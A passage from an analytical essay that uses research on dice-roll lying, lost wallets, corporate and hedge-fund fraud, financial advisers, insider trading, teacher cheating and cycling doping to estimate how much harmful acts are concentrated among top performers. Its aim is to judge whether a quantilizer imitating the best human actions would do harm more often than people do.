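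The most important assumption is that students told as few lies as possible. If one student turns a 3 into a 4 and another turns a 4 into a 5, the table shows only one extra 5 and one missing 3, as if a single student had lied. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that about 39% of the students were honest whatever they rolled. They reason that only honest people would claim nothing, and that honest people should roll each number equally often, so the 6.4% who claimed nothing are a sixth of the honest group. If everyone else lied whenever they had not rolled a 5, then 51% of students lied, only 36% of the lies were claims of a 5, and R(q) is about 1.0. With the largest number of lies that fits the table, R(q) is about 0.7. So 1.8 is the highest ratio the data allow if nobody lied downwards, and the true figure could well be lower.

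Finally, the calculation counts all lies as equally harmful, even though a student who reports a 1 as a 5 takes four francs too many and one who reports a 3 as a 4 takes only one. Measuring harm by the money wrongly taken raises the ratio from 1.8 to about 2.0, assuming the students who lied to get four francs had rolled similar numbers to those who lied to get five.

### Why some liars stop short of the top

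Many of the students who lied seem to have claimed four francs, even though they could have claimed the maximum of five with no risk of being caught. This lowered the share of five-franc claims that were lies.

One possible reason is that a smaller lie is easier to believe. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 people who were new to the experiment to guess what others had claimed, and 25 of them did not expect too many claims of four francs. To them, a claim of four francs looks honest. But students weren't just trying to look honest to the experimenter. In another version, 137 students took their winnings from an envelope of coins, sealed up the rest and dropped it in a box, so nobody could know who had taken what. About 24% still took exactly four francs.

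Some may have wanted to avoid looking greedy, even to themselves. When 34 students could choose any payment from zero to five francs without having to roll a die or lie, only 85% took all five.

An extreme result may also look more suspicious if it is rare. *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* reports an experiment in which people drew a number and could report a different one. Partial lying, where people lie but don't claim the highest number, increased as the highest number became less likely. Fear of looking suspicious could also keep some real cheats out of the top 1%. For example, an employee who inflates sales figures may prefer to report a good year rather than the best in the company's history.

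Rare top payoffs have another effect, which works in the opposite direction. Abeler and colleagues had people draw a chip worth either £4 or £10 from an envelope and write down its value. In one version 10% of the chips were worth £10, and in the other 60% were. If nobody lied downwards, the results were roughly as follows:

| Honest chance of £10 | People | Claimed £10 | Liars among all people | Liars among £10 claims | R(q) |
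|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 146 | 45% | 35% | 78% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 328 | 87% | 27% | 31% | 1.15 |

When £10 chips were rare, about 39% of people who had drawn £4 lied, compared with 67% in the other version. But far fewer people truthfully claimed £10, so a £10 claim was much more likely to be false.

Both ratios equal the 1/q bound for the group that claimed £10, because with only two payoffs every profitable lie is a claim to the higher one. The ratios are still small because so many people lied. Even if the envelope had contained no £10 chips, R(q) would have been below 2.9 with a base rate of 35%.

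The same ceiling explains an odd result among the 111 Zurich students who did the die task twice. The share who claimed five francs rose from 32% the first time to 52% the second. Under the same assumptions as before, the share of those claims that were false rose from 47% to 68%, but R(1%) fell from 2.5 to 1.5 because lying increased even faster overall.

### A payoff with a ceiling

The die task also differs from most real cheating because a liar can't claim more than a lucky honest person. If the students could have claimed six francs, which no honest roll would pay, and everyone who lied to get five had claimed six instead, the top 18% of claims would all have been lies. R(1%) would then be about 3.5, the highest value possible when 29% of people lie.

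A fraudster can report profits that no honest firm could match, though honest payoffs have no fixed limit either. The die task can't show whether liars or honest people can reach higher payoffs, because it caps everyone's payoff at five francs.

The die-roll task also offers only one way to cheat, which takes no skill. Among the prisoners in the RAND survey, those who planned their crimes carefully earned more. If skilled cheats earn far more than clumsy ones, harm could be concentrated among the top earners, and a die-roll experiment would not show it.

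Tasks that depend on ability give a rough idea of what happens when honest payoffs vary more. In the matrix task, people look for pairs of numbers that add up to ten and then report how many they found. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) find in *The Truth About Lies* that about as many people lie in this task as in the die task, but that they exaggerate much less. Usually few people, if any, claim the maximum. Someone who found four pairs and claims six is still in the middle of the ranking, so these lies probably put fewer liars among the top earners than lies in the die task do.

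### Do larger rewards bring more lies?

If people cheat only when the gain exceeds a fixed threshold, as in the simplest version of Becker's model, more of them should lie as the rewards grow. Harmful actions would then be most common among those with the highest payoffs.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found no sign that tripling the payments led more people to claim the maximum. Of the 80 students who could earn up to 15 francs, 32.5% claimed the maximum, compared with 39% of the 79 students who played for the usual amounts in the same sessions. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

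Abeler and colleagues combined 90 studies of die rolls, coin flips and similar private draws, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. They converted the claims to a scale on which 0 is the average payoff of honest people and 1 means that everyone claims the maximum. The average was only 0.23, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. (The Zurich students were less honest than most, at about 0.41.)

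The most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, but the amount made almost no difference. Each extra dollar went with a fall of 0.005 on the scale in comparisons between studies and a rise of 0.003 in comparisons within studies. At the within-study rate, an extra $20 would raise the average by only 0.06.

The pooled average also gives a rough ratio for the simplest task, in which people win a dollar by reporting heads on a private coin flip. An average of 0.23 means that about 62% of them report heads. Around 12% of all participants are therefore lying, and all of the liars are among the winners, so R(q) is about 1.6 for any q up to 62%.

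That figure may not describe any real group of people. Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises behavioural science research, argues that even coin-flip studies differ too much to combine meaningfully. It was criticising the pooled analysis by Gerlach and colleagues, but the objection also applies to an average across 90 studies. The objection is weaker against the finding on stakes, because comparisons within a study hold most of the design constant.

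Gerlach and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks, with 565 experiments and 44,050 choices, and did find that the size of the reward affects how much people lie. The effect came from games in which one participant profits by misleading another, for example by recommending the option that pays the other person less. In private tasks such as the die roll, larger rewards did not increase lying.

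Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy suggested in 2017 that people hold back from lying in private tasks because they fear exposure, since someone could be secretly watching the die roll. They compared the usual task with one in which people first chose a number in their heads, then rolled the die and reported whether the two matched. Nobody could expose a lie about the number chosen. People lied more when the stakes were higher in this version, but not in the usual one.

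People may worry more about exposure when they stand to gain more. The hurdle to lying would then grow with the gain, which could cancel out the larger temptation. Where exposure is impossible, only the temptation grows. The most profitable human frauds may therefore depend on how safe the fraudster feels, but we can't tell from the pooled figures on stakes.

Groups may also respond differently from individuals. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a pooled analysis of 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people who could cheat together, finds more dishonesty when the financial incentives are high. This is worrying because corporate fraud often needs several people to cooperate. But the groups were more honest when their cheating hurt a third party, as most corporate fraud does.

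In the usual die task, lying costs only the experimenter money. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also tried a version in which every franc a student claimed came out of another student's payment. Of the 78 students who could claim money in this version, 27% claimed the maximum, almost the same share as in the usual version run alongside it. The group was too small to rule out a modest effect, and Gerlach and colleagues found that harm to others influences how much people lie.

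Researchers are still testing whether incentives affect lying in the die task. In April 2026, Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo registered a new trial on this question, *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*.

### Lost wallets

The largest test outside the laboratory is evidence against the hurdle argument. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), research assistants handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and public buildings in 355 cities across 40 countries. They told an employee at the counter that they had found the wallet in the street, asked them to take care of it and left. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held local money worth $13.45, adjusted for the cost of living.

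Employees contacted the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. In those three countries, employees contacted the owners of 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% of those with the smaller sum and 72% of those with the larger one.

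Few people expected this. Offered a prize for accuracy, 299 members of the public predicted on average that Americans would report 73% of the empty wallets but only 55% of those with $94.15. The predictions of 279 leading economists were somewhat closer, at 69% and 66%.

Cohn and colleagues found little evidence that employees feared punishment. Security cameras, bystanders and differences between American states' laws on lost property did not explain the pattern. Employees also weren't reporting the wallets and keeping the cash, since more than 98% of the money was still there when the researchers collected some of the wallets.

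They think two motives explain the results. One is concern for the owner. In the same three countries, leaving the key out of wallets that held $13.45 lowered the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points, although the key was valuable only to the owner. The other is that people don't want to see themselves as thieves. In surveys, people said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money.

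In terms of the hurdle model, moral discomfort grew faster than the gain. To illustrate the effect on R(q), suppose that people find 100 wallets with no money, 100 with $13.45 and 100 with $94.15, and that they also do 100 lawful things that pay each of those amounts. They fail to report 54 of the wallets with no money, 39 of those with $13.45 and 28 of those with $94.15. If we assume that they keep the contents, 28 of the 128 acts with the highest payoff are harmful, or 22%, compared with 29% of all 421 acts. R(q) is then about 0.76 for any q up to 30%, so a quantilizer would do harm less often than the people it imitates.

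The result reverses if we count the money lost instead of the number of thefts. The 28 wallets that held $94.15 each account for 83% of the missing money, which makes R(q) about 2.7. People steal the larger sum less often in this example, but each theft costs the owner seven times as much.

In the wallet experiment, an employee who ignores an empty wallet may be busy rather than dishonest, so some of the apparent harm at the bottom of the ranking may be neglect. If more of the people who ignore empty wallets are only busy, the first ratio is too low. The employees were also at work and had just accepted the wallet from a stranger who trusted them to deal with it. Someone who finds cash in an empty street might behave differently.

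Even $94.15 is tiny compared with what a finance director could steal. If moral discomfort kept growing faster than the gain, there would be hardly any large frauds. If it levelled off, a gain of a million dollars might overwhelm it. None of these experiments offers enough money to find out.

### Can we trust research on dishonesty?

Journals have retracted several well-known papers in this field. In 2021 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a 2012 paper that reported people are more honest if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. Other researchers had found strong evidence that the data in one of its experiments were fabricated. *Psychological Science* retracted two papers in 2023, including one that linked cheating with creativity.

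Other findings failed to replicate without any suggestion of fraud. In an influential 2008 experiment, people cheated less on the matrix task after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. When 25 research teams repeated the experiment, their combined results, published in 2018, showed no such effect.

Publication bias is a wider problem, because studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Gerlach and colleagues found substantial evidence of it in almost all their measures of dishonesty. They also found more dishonesty in laboratory experiments than in studies done elsewhere, so the base rates from Zurich may be too high for everyday life. If lying is rarer outside the laboratory, the 1/p ceiling is higher and R(q) can rise further.

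The discredited findings mostly concern ways to make people more or less honest, whereas the ratios above depend on how claims are spread across the payoffs. That pattern has held up well. In almost all of the experiments with six equally likely outcomes that Abeler and colleagues collected, more than a sixth of people claimed the second-highest payoff, as did the students in Zurich.

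## Are the most rewarded firms and financiers more often frauds?

Executives and financiers can gain far more by cheating than anyone can in a dice experiment, but it is harder to tell how many of them cheat. An experimenter knows how often honest people would roll a 5, but nobody knows how many companies would report record profits if they were all honest. Most of the evidence comes from exposed frauds, so estimates of how common fraud is depend on how many stay hidden.

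### How much fraud stays hidden?

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen to estimate how common corporate fraud is. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001. It collapsed after a scandal broke late that year at one of its clients, the energy company Enron, and its other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for old frauds, as did journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

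Dyck and colleagues assumed that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies before the scandal, and that the extra scrutiny then exposed all of it. If so, the rate of fraud exposed at former Andersen clients is the true rate for everyone, and

share of frauds normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Among former Andersen clients, 14.4% had to correct past accounts for something worse than a clerical error, compared with 4.9% of the others. Dividing 4.9% by 14.4% gives a detection rate of 34%. For securities fraud that auditors helped to expose, the rate is 29%. Combining the two types of misconduct gives a best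 estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were ordinary companies holds up fairly well. They looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of actual or likely fraud in 1998–2000, and there was no clear gap in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. But the assumption that this scrutiny exposed every fraud is surely too strong. If some frauds at former Andersen clients stayed hidden, the true detection rate is below a third and fraud is more common than estimated.

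In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large listed companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the detection rate to include undetected frauds gives 10%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%. The detected frauds are strictly only alleged, because companies settle such cases before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) found that a company loses about 25% of its market value when its fraud is exposed. To estimate the cost of fraud, Dyck and colleagues used this figure for exposed frauds and about 11% for hidden ones. The average, weighted by the share of frauds that are exposed, is 15.6%. If 10% of companies are committing fraud, this destroys 1.6% of the value of all listed shares each year, or about $830 billion in 2021.

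Hidden fraud also lowers the highest possible concentration ratio, R(q). The ratio could be as high as 29 if 3.4% of companies were frauds, but no higher than 10 if the true rate were 10%. An estimated 41% of large companies misstate their accounts each year, so the ratio for misstatements can't exceed 2.4.

### Large companies and profitable ones

Dyck and colleagues repeated the experiment with companies below $750 million in assets, which lets us calculate R(q) with company size as the payoff. Size is a crude measure of success, but running a large company generally pays better than running a small one. The large companies are the top 26% of companies under ordinary scrutiny and the top 31% of former Andersen clients.

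| Type of misconduct | Ordinary scrutiny: large / small companies | R(26%) | Former Andersen clients: large / small companies | R(31%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 2.0% / 0.5% | 2.3 | 4.2% / 1.7% | 1.7 |
| Enforcement by the market regulator | 1.9% / 0.5% | 2.2 | 3.7% / 0.8% | 2.2 |
| Corrected accounts | 4.9% / 4.6% | 1.0 | 14.4% / 10.9% | 1.2 |

Large companies commit more than their share of serious fraud, but part of the gap in lawsuits exists because lawyers have less to gain from suing small companies. The lawsuit ratio falls from 2.3 under ordinary scrutiny to 1.7 among former Andersen clients, which received extra scrutiny. The highest possible ratios for the two groups are about 3.8 and 3.2. The figures for former Andersen clients are rough, since only 28 of them faced a fraud lawsuit and 19 faced enforcement.

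But among large companies in 1998–2000, those with higher profit margins were less likely to have a securities fraud exposed, even after allowing for size, debt and industry. They also scored lower on two statistical measures that accountants use to spot manipulation, so the pattern probably isn't just a failure to catch fraud at profitable companies. If we ranked these companies by profit margin, R(q) would probably be below 1.

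The margins come from the companies' own accounts, and a company that falsifies its accounts often does so to raise its profit (the "leaker" problem described earlier). Suppose 10% of companies commit fraud, their true profits average half a standard deviation below those of honest companies, and each fraudulent company overstates its profit by one standard deviation. If profits in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, R(1%) is about 0.26 when we rank companies by true profit and 2.8 when we rank them by reported profit.

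A quantilizer that ranked business decisions by reported profit would face the higher ratio, even though the frauds are worse businesses. In the Andersen data, fraud was linked to low margins despite any inflation of reported profits, so the link would probably be stronger if we could see true profits.

### Companies that beat their targets

A study of large American manufacturers in the S&P 500 seems to contradict this. In *Why "good" firms do bad things*, Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010) found that companies were more likely to act illegally when they performed above their own aspirations or outsiders' expectations. They explain this by hubris and by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. After a great year, managers may believe they can get away with more, or be desperate not to do worse.

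Both results can be true. A supermarket chain that aims for a 2% profit margin and makes 3% has beaten its target, but its margin is still far thinner than a typical software company's. Mishina and colleagues also counted illegal acts in general, whereas the Andersen study was about fraud against investors.

Beating expectations had a stronger effect on prominent companies, according to the study's abstract. A company counted as prominent if it was on *Fortune*'s list of most admired companies, according to Pacific Standard's *Moral Dilemma of ‘What Have You Done For Me Lately?’*. Prominent companies were responsible for 382 of the 469 illegal incidents in the sample between 1990 and 1999, or 81%.

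The ratio depends on what share of the companies were prominent. If 40% were, R(40%) for incidents would be 2.0, but if 70% were, R(70%) would be only 1.2. The researchers also took some of the incidents from major newspapers, which are more likely to report an offence by a famous company than the same offence by an obscure one.

### Hedge funds that avoid small losses

Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients, compete almost entirely on their returns. In *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, Bollen and Pool (2009) found signs of cheating in small monthly returns rather than spectacular ones. Funds reported far more small gains than small losses, though without manipulation the two should be about equally common.

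Skill at avoiding small losses probably doesn't explain the gap, because the gap was absent in the three months before an audit, and skill should not vanish when an auditor is due. The gap also disappeared when Bollen and Pool measured returns over two months instead of one, which suggests that managers who report a small loss as a small gain usually have to reverse the difference soon afterwards.

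InvestmentNews reported in *Hedge fund fudging scrutinized* that about 10% of the funds had distorted returns. A fund that reports a gain of 0.1% instead of a loss of 0.2% moves up only slightly in the ranking. If all the distortions were of this kind, none would be in the top 1% of monthly returns, and R(1%) would be zero. But the method can't rule out larger frauds, because an invented return of 8% doesn't leave a visible gap in the data. Bollen and Pool warn that small markups may be a sign of more serious violations.

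Managers have other ways to shift returns from one period to another. CFA Institute (2012) describes research on funds that inflate their December results, including those with the most to lose from a poor year. Some underreport their gains early in the year and add the difference to December. This can put December near the top of a monthly ranking but hardly changes the fund's position over the whole year. In the last days of December, others buy more of the shares they already hold, which pushes up the price until January. This raises the fund's return for the year and lowers it for the next.

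### The best financial advisers

The best data on individuals cover American financial advisers, because a public database lists customer disputes and disciplinary actions against them. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that about 7% of advisers have a record of misconduct, and that 0.60% have new misconduct recorded each year. They counted only six of the database's 23 categories as misconduct, including disputes that ended with a payment to the customer, and left out complaints that the customer withdrew or lost.

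In an earlier version of the study, Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was less common at older firms and at firms where more people wanted to work, as measured by followers on a professional networking site. The kind of customer also matters, since a pension fund is harder to fool than a retired couple and more likely to notice. At UBS Financial Services, which advises households, about one in seven advisers had a record of misconduct, compared with one in seventy at UBS Securities, an affiliate that probably deals mainly with institutions.

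The pattern is reversed for individuals. Honda (2025), in *Career Incentives, Risk-Taking, and Sorting Dynamics*, matched the database with the rankings of top advisers in *Barron's*, a financial newspaper. The matched data cover 2000 to 2018 and contain about 12.9 million adviser-years, where an adviser-year is one adviser working for one year. Advisers who made the list at least once account for 46,553 of these, or 0.36%.

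| Event in a given year | All advisers | Top advisers | R(0.36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute that the adviser settled or lost | 0.35% | 1.51% | 4.3 |
| Dispute that ended without a payment | 0.41% | 2.23% | 5.4 |
| Disciplinary action by employer or regulator | 0.26% | 0.26% | 1.0 |

These are among the few ratios for the very top of a profession that come directly from data. All are far below the 1/q bound of 277.

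It isn't clear that top advisers are more dishonest. They manage more money and probably have more clients, so they have more opportunities to upset somebody. Unsuccessful complaints are even more overrepresented among them than successful ones, which suggests that they attract more complaints of every kind. When Honda compared them with advisers of similar experience and qualifications at the same firm, in the same county and year, the ratio for disputes settled or lost before they were ranked fell to about 2.5.

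Other features of the data could hide misconduct at the top. *Barron's* considers compliance records when it ranks advisers, so its list may exclude some of the worst offenders. Top advisers' settlements are about twice as large as those of similar colleagues. If we measure harm by the money paid, R(0.36%) is roughly 9 instead of 4.3, though the settlements may be larger only because the clients are richer.

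Honda also looked at chief executives and other top managers who were registered as advisers. At firms with fewer than 150 representatives, regulators took action against top managers about four times as often as against the average adviser. The rate was considerably lower at larger firms, so top managers at the biggest firms were not the most frequent offenders, at least as far as regulators could tell.

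### Profits from inside information

Insider trading is probably the clearest case of a harmful act that pays extremely well. In *Information networks*, Ahern (2017) studied American cases from 2009 to 2013 in which people traded on or passed along secret information about a company. The 622 people involved made $928 million in total. On average, the share price moved 35% in the traders' favour over 21 trading days, or about a month. For tips about mergers, the average was 43% over 31 days.

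The median trader made about $72,000 per tip. By the earlier estimate for American single men, the top 1% of monthly incomes started at around $16,800 in 2002, so well over half of these gains would probably be in the top 1% for the month. R(1%) for this offence would then be at least 50. Spread over a year, the median gain from one tip adds only $6,000 a month, which is not enough by itself to reach the top 1%.

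Inside traders can be a small minority of a month's top earners even when the ratio is 50. If one person in 10,000 makes an illegal trade in a given month, and half of those trades put the trader in the top 1% of earners, inside traders make up 0.5% of that group. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1% would trade illegally 50 times as often as people do, but only once in 200 attempts.

The cases are also far from typical. Ahern infers from how regulators look for insider trading that the data underrepresent small, opportunistic traders and overrepresent rich chief executives and fund managers. Top executives were the most common occupation in the sample, at 17%. If the sample omitted nine small traders outside the top 1% for every trader it included, correcting for this would lower R(1%) from 50 to 5.

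In *The Dollar Profits to Insider Trading*, Cziraki and Gider (2021) studied company insiders in general, not only those the authorities had accused. The median insider made $464 a year. Insiders tended to earn their highest percentage returns on small or infrequent trades, so a high return often brought in little money. Ranking trades by percentage return would therefore put many more insiders at the top than ranking them by dollar profit.

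### What happens to those who get caught

All these rankings use gross payoff, so they ignore punishment. For companies, the penalty is severe, and almost all of the 25% loss that Karpoff, Lee and Martin found comes from reputational damage. Investors, suppliers and customers demand better terms from a company they no longer trust.

But shareholders bear most of this loss, and the executives who commit fraud often own few of the shares. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of a company worth $1 billion. If a fraud costs the company 15.6% of its value, the average, shareholders lose $156 million, of which the chief executive loses $1.56 million. A $2 million bonus for meeting a profit target would more than make up for that.

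This leaves out what happens to the executive. Karpoff and co-workers also found in 2008, as Egan and colleagues report, that chief executives who lose their jobs after regulators take action do worse in later work. A third of frauds come to light, so an executive weighs perhaps a one in three chance of losing a career against a bonus paid either way. The lost career may matter little to someone near retirement.

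Advisers face milder penalties. About half of those who commit misconduct leave their firm within a year, compared with a normal rate of 19%. Of those who leave, 44% find another job in the industry within a year. The earlier version of the study estimated their loss of pay at 10%, which would not move a very high earner far down the ranking.

The penalty also seems smaller for promising advisers. Honda found that a settled dispute or regulatory action normally raised an adviser's chance of leaving the firm by about 12 percentage points, but by only about 2 points for advisers who would later make the *Barron's* list. Firms may protect employees who bring in a lot of money. The gap could also arise because advisers whose careers ended after a dispute never had the chance to make the list. Advisers who had already made the list had no such advantage, and their increase was again about 12 points.

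### If it is harder to catch people at the top

We can correct the ratio of fraud rates between two groups for uneven detection by dividing each group's observed rate by the share of its frauds that investigators catch.

Suppose investigators expose fraud at 6% of the top 1% of companies and at 4% of the rest, a ratio of 1.5. If they catch only a fifth of the frauds at the top but half of the others, the true rates are 30% and 8%, and the ratio is 3.75. (R(1%) is slightly lower, at about 3.65, because it compares the top companies with all companies, including themselves.) If they instead catch half of the frauds at the top and a fifth of the others, the true rates are 12% and 20%, and the ratio is 0.6, which means fraud is less common among the top companies.

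There are good reasons to expect successful frauds to be caught either less often or more often than others. A successful financier has expensive lawyers and a reputation that makes accusations hard to believe. According to Dyck and colleagues, the American market regulator received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, and failed to act on them. On the other hand, lawyers prefer to sue companies that can afford large settlements, and Ahern's cases suggest that regulators are more likely to notice big trades than small ones.

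Detection rates appear to differ less by company size in the Andersen data than in the example. Ordinary scrutiny led to lawsuits over 47% of securities frauds at large companies and 29% at small ones. It detected 34% of misstated accounts at large companies and 42% at small ones. Correcting for these rates would change an observed large-to-small ratio of 1.5 to 0.9 for lawsuits and 1.9 for misstated accounts.

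Neither figure applies directly to the most successful companies, since assets above $750 million are a much lower bar than the top 1%. The Andersen method could in principle estimate detection for the top 1%, but the top 1% of the 353 large former clients is only three or four companies.

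## Are the top finishers in tests, sport and research more often cheats?

Schools, sporting bodies and citation databases publish rankings, so the top finishers are easy to identify. To estimate R(q), we also need the rate of cheating among top finishers and among everyone ranked, and researchers have at least a rough idea of both in a few fields.

### When pay depends on rank

In a contest that pays mostly by rank, a tiny difference in performance can decide who gets nearly all the money. A cyclist who finishes an 80-hour race 0.2% faster gains almost ten minutes, which could easily be the gap between winning and coming tenth. In most jobs, by contrast, someone who works 1% better earns about 1% more at best.

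Suppose 100 equally good contestants compete for a single prize, and their performances on the day follow a bell curve. Each has a 1% chance of winning. If one of them cheats and improves by a quarter of a standard deviation, their chance rises to about 1.8%. If they improve by half a standard deviation, it rises to about 3.2%, which more than triples their expected winnings, although they will still probably lose.

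As cheating spreads, honest contestants fall behind and have more reason to cheat too. The concentration ratio then drops. If a cheat is k times as likely as an honest contestant to finish at the top, and a fraction p of all contestants cheat, then

R(q) = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)p)

With k = 3, the ratio is 2.9 if 1% of contestants cheat, 1.5 if half do and 1.15 if 80% do. Cheating gives the same advantage in all three cases.

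### Teachers who changed the answers

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago schools who had inflated their pupils' scores on a multiple-choice test, for example by altering the answer sheets. They had every answer from about 20,000 pupils per grade per year between 1993 and 2000.

They looked for two signs. The first was a large gain in a class's average score that disappeared the following year, since pupils don't learn anything when a teacher corrects their answers. They ranked the classes by gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

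(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class at the 95th percentile one year whose pupils fall to the 10th the next scores 0.95² + (1 − 0.10)², or about 1.71 out of a possible 2. A class at the 50th percentile both years scores 0.5.

The second sign was a strange pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, based on the pupil's background and past and future scores. They looked for improbable blocks of identical answers and for classes whose answers were unusually alike, throughout the test or only on certain questions. They also looked for pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right. In one suspect class, more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine questions in a row. That class had gained an average of 1.7 years' worth of progress, and its scores fell the next year.

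Honest classes can show either sign, or both, by chance. Jacob and Levitt therefore used classes whose answers were only slightly unusual to estimate how many honest classes would show both, and treated the excess as cheating. They estimated that teachers cheated on any given test in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes, depending on the cut-offs, and on at least one of the year's four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes.

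Counting how many of these classes had the largest gains would be circular, because a large gain is part of the rule for finding them. If gains in successive years were unrelated, only classes with gains in about the top third could pass the strictest cut-off, so R(34%) would be about 2.9 whatever the teachers had done.

We can mostly avoid this problem by using the answer patterns alone. Jacob and Levitt sorted the classes with the largest gains by how suspicious their answers were. If suspicious answers had nothing to do with gains, 1% of each group would be among the most suspicious 1% of all classes. The actual shares were much higher:

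| Classes ranked by gain | Share with answers in the most suspicious 1% | R(q) for suspicious answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 5.3% | 5.3 |
| Top 5% | 8.9% | 8.9 |
| Top 1% | 21% | 21 |

Some of these classes were probably honest. Among the top 1% by gain, the classes with the most suspicious answers kept only 16% of their extra gain the following year, while those with unsuspicious answers kept 81%. If gains from cheating vanish and honest gains fade at the normal rate, about 80% of the most suspicious classes cheated. The classes that cheated make up 17% of the top 1% by gain. Dividing 17% by the overall rate of 1.1% to 2.1% gives an R(1%) of about 8 to 16.

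That estimate is probably too high. The method misses most mild cheating, which is less likely to lift a class to the top. Jacob and Levitt tested the method by altering answer sheets themselves. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of the students in a class, it detected the changes only 4% of the time. If the true rate of cheating was 5% per test and all the additional cheating was in classes below the top 1%, R(1%) would be about 3.4. The answer patterns also aren't fully independent of the gains, because the method uses past scores to predict answers, so a sudden improvement makes correct answers look more surprising.

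Still, a high ratio is to be expected where the cheating itself produces the score, as with the copied answer key mentioned earlier. Using a score that the cheating didn't produce can avoid this problem. In *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002), Jacob and Levitt describe how Chicago's school authority retested 117 classes a few weeks after the 2002 official exam, using a different version of the test and its own staff. These are the average reading gains since the previous year, in points. A typical pupil gains about 15.

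| Type of class | Gain on official test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classes with large gains and suspicious answers did best on the official test, but on the retest they gained slightly less than the city's official average of 14.3. In maths they stayed a little above average, gaining 19.3 compared with 16.9. Jacob and Levitt suggest this is because they picked these classes partly for their large gains, some of which were real.

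Cheats may also fall short of the top if they cheat to hide poor work. The teachers of the classes with ordinary gains seem to have cheated to hide poor teaching, and their classes ended up near the middle of the ranking.

Chicago's rules encouraged this by penalizing low scores rather than rewarding the best class. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils met national norms in reading, and it soon began to hold back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in average or better ones. If we ranked classes by their scores instead of their gains, we would probably find far fewer cheats at the top.

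### A podium full of dopers

Professional cycling is much closer to a pure contest. *Reasoned Decision of the United States Anti-Doping Agency on Disqualification and Ineligibility* (2012) sets out the agency's case for banning the cyclist Lance Armstrong for life. It links 20 of the 21 podium places in the Tour de France from 1999 to 2005 to likely doping. The evidence is admissions, sanctions, public investigations and blood tests that exceeded the sport's limit for red blood cells. Armstrong took seven of those places. Between 1996 and 2010, riders with similar evidence against them took 36 of the 45 places, including 16 of the 24 in the years outside Armstrong's run of victories.

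The podium figure of 20 out of 21, or 95%, gives a high R(q) only if doping was much less common among all the riders. R(q) for the podium is about 1.2 if 80% of all the riders doped, 1.9 if half did and 4.8 if a fifth did. The share among all riders is much harder to establish than the share on the podium.

Doping could greatly improve a rider's chances even if the ratio were only 1.2. If 80% of riders doped, dopers outnumbered clean riders by four to one in the race and by twenty to one on the podium, so a doper was five times as likely as a clean rider to reach it. As with Baumol's warlike nobles, a quantilizer that imitated the top finishers would nearly always do harm despite the low ratio.

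Doping was probably common among riders who finished lower down. Eleven of Armstrong's former teammates gave evidence, and USADA concluded that he expected teammates to follow the team's doping programme or be replaced. These riders were helping Armstrong win. If all nine members of a team dope and one reaches the podium, the other eight finish below it.

Investigators also look harder at winners. USADA built its case mainly on sworn statements from more than two dozen witnesses, and nobody is likely to collect that much evidence about a rider who finished ninetieth. A similar count for the rest of the field would therefore miss more cheats and make the ratio look too high.

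Anonymous surveys partly solve this problem, because everyone answers the same question. In a study published in 2018, Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Athletics Championships and the Pan Arab Games in Doha. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a 2026 review, reports their estimates that 43.6% of the athletes at the first event and 57.1% at the second had doped in the past year. Official tests were positive for only 0.5% and 3.6%.

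The survey used a randomised response technique, which hides what any one person has admitted. In a simple version, chance decides whether an athlete answers a question about doping or a harmless one, and the researchers don't know which. Suppose two-thirds of athletes get the doping question, and half of the others truthfully answer yes to the harmless one. If 45% of all answers are yes, about 17 percentage points come from the harmless question. The other 28 come from the two-thirds who were asked about doping, so about 42.5% of that group admit to it.

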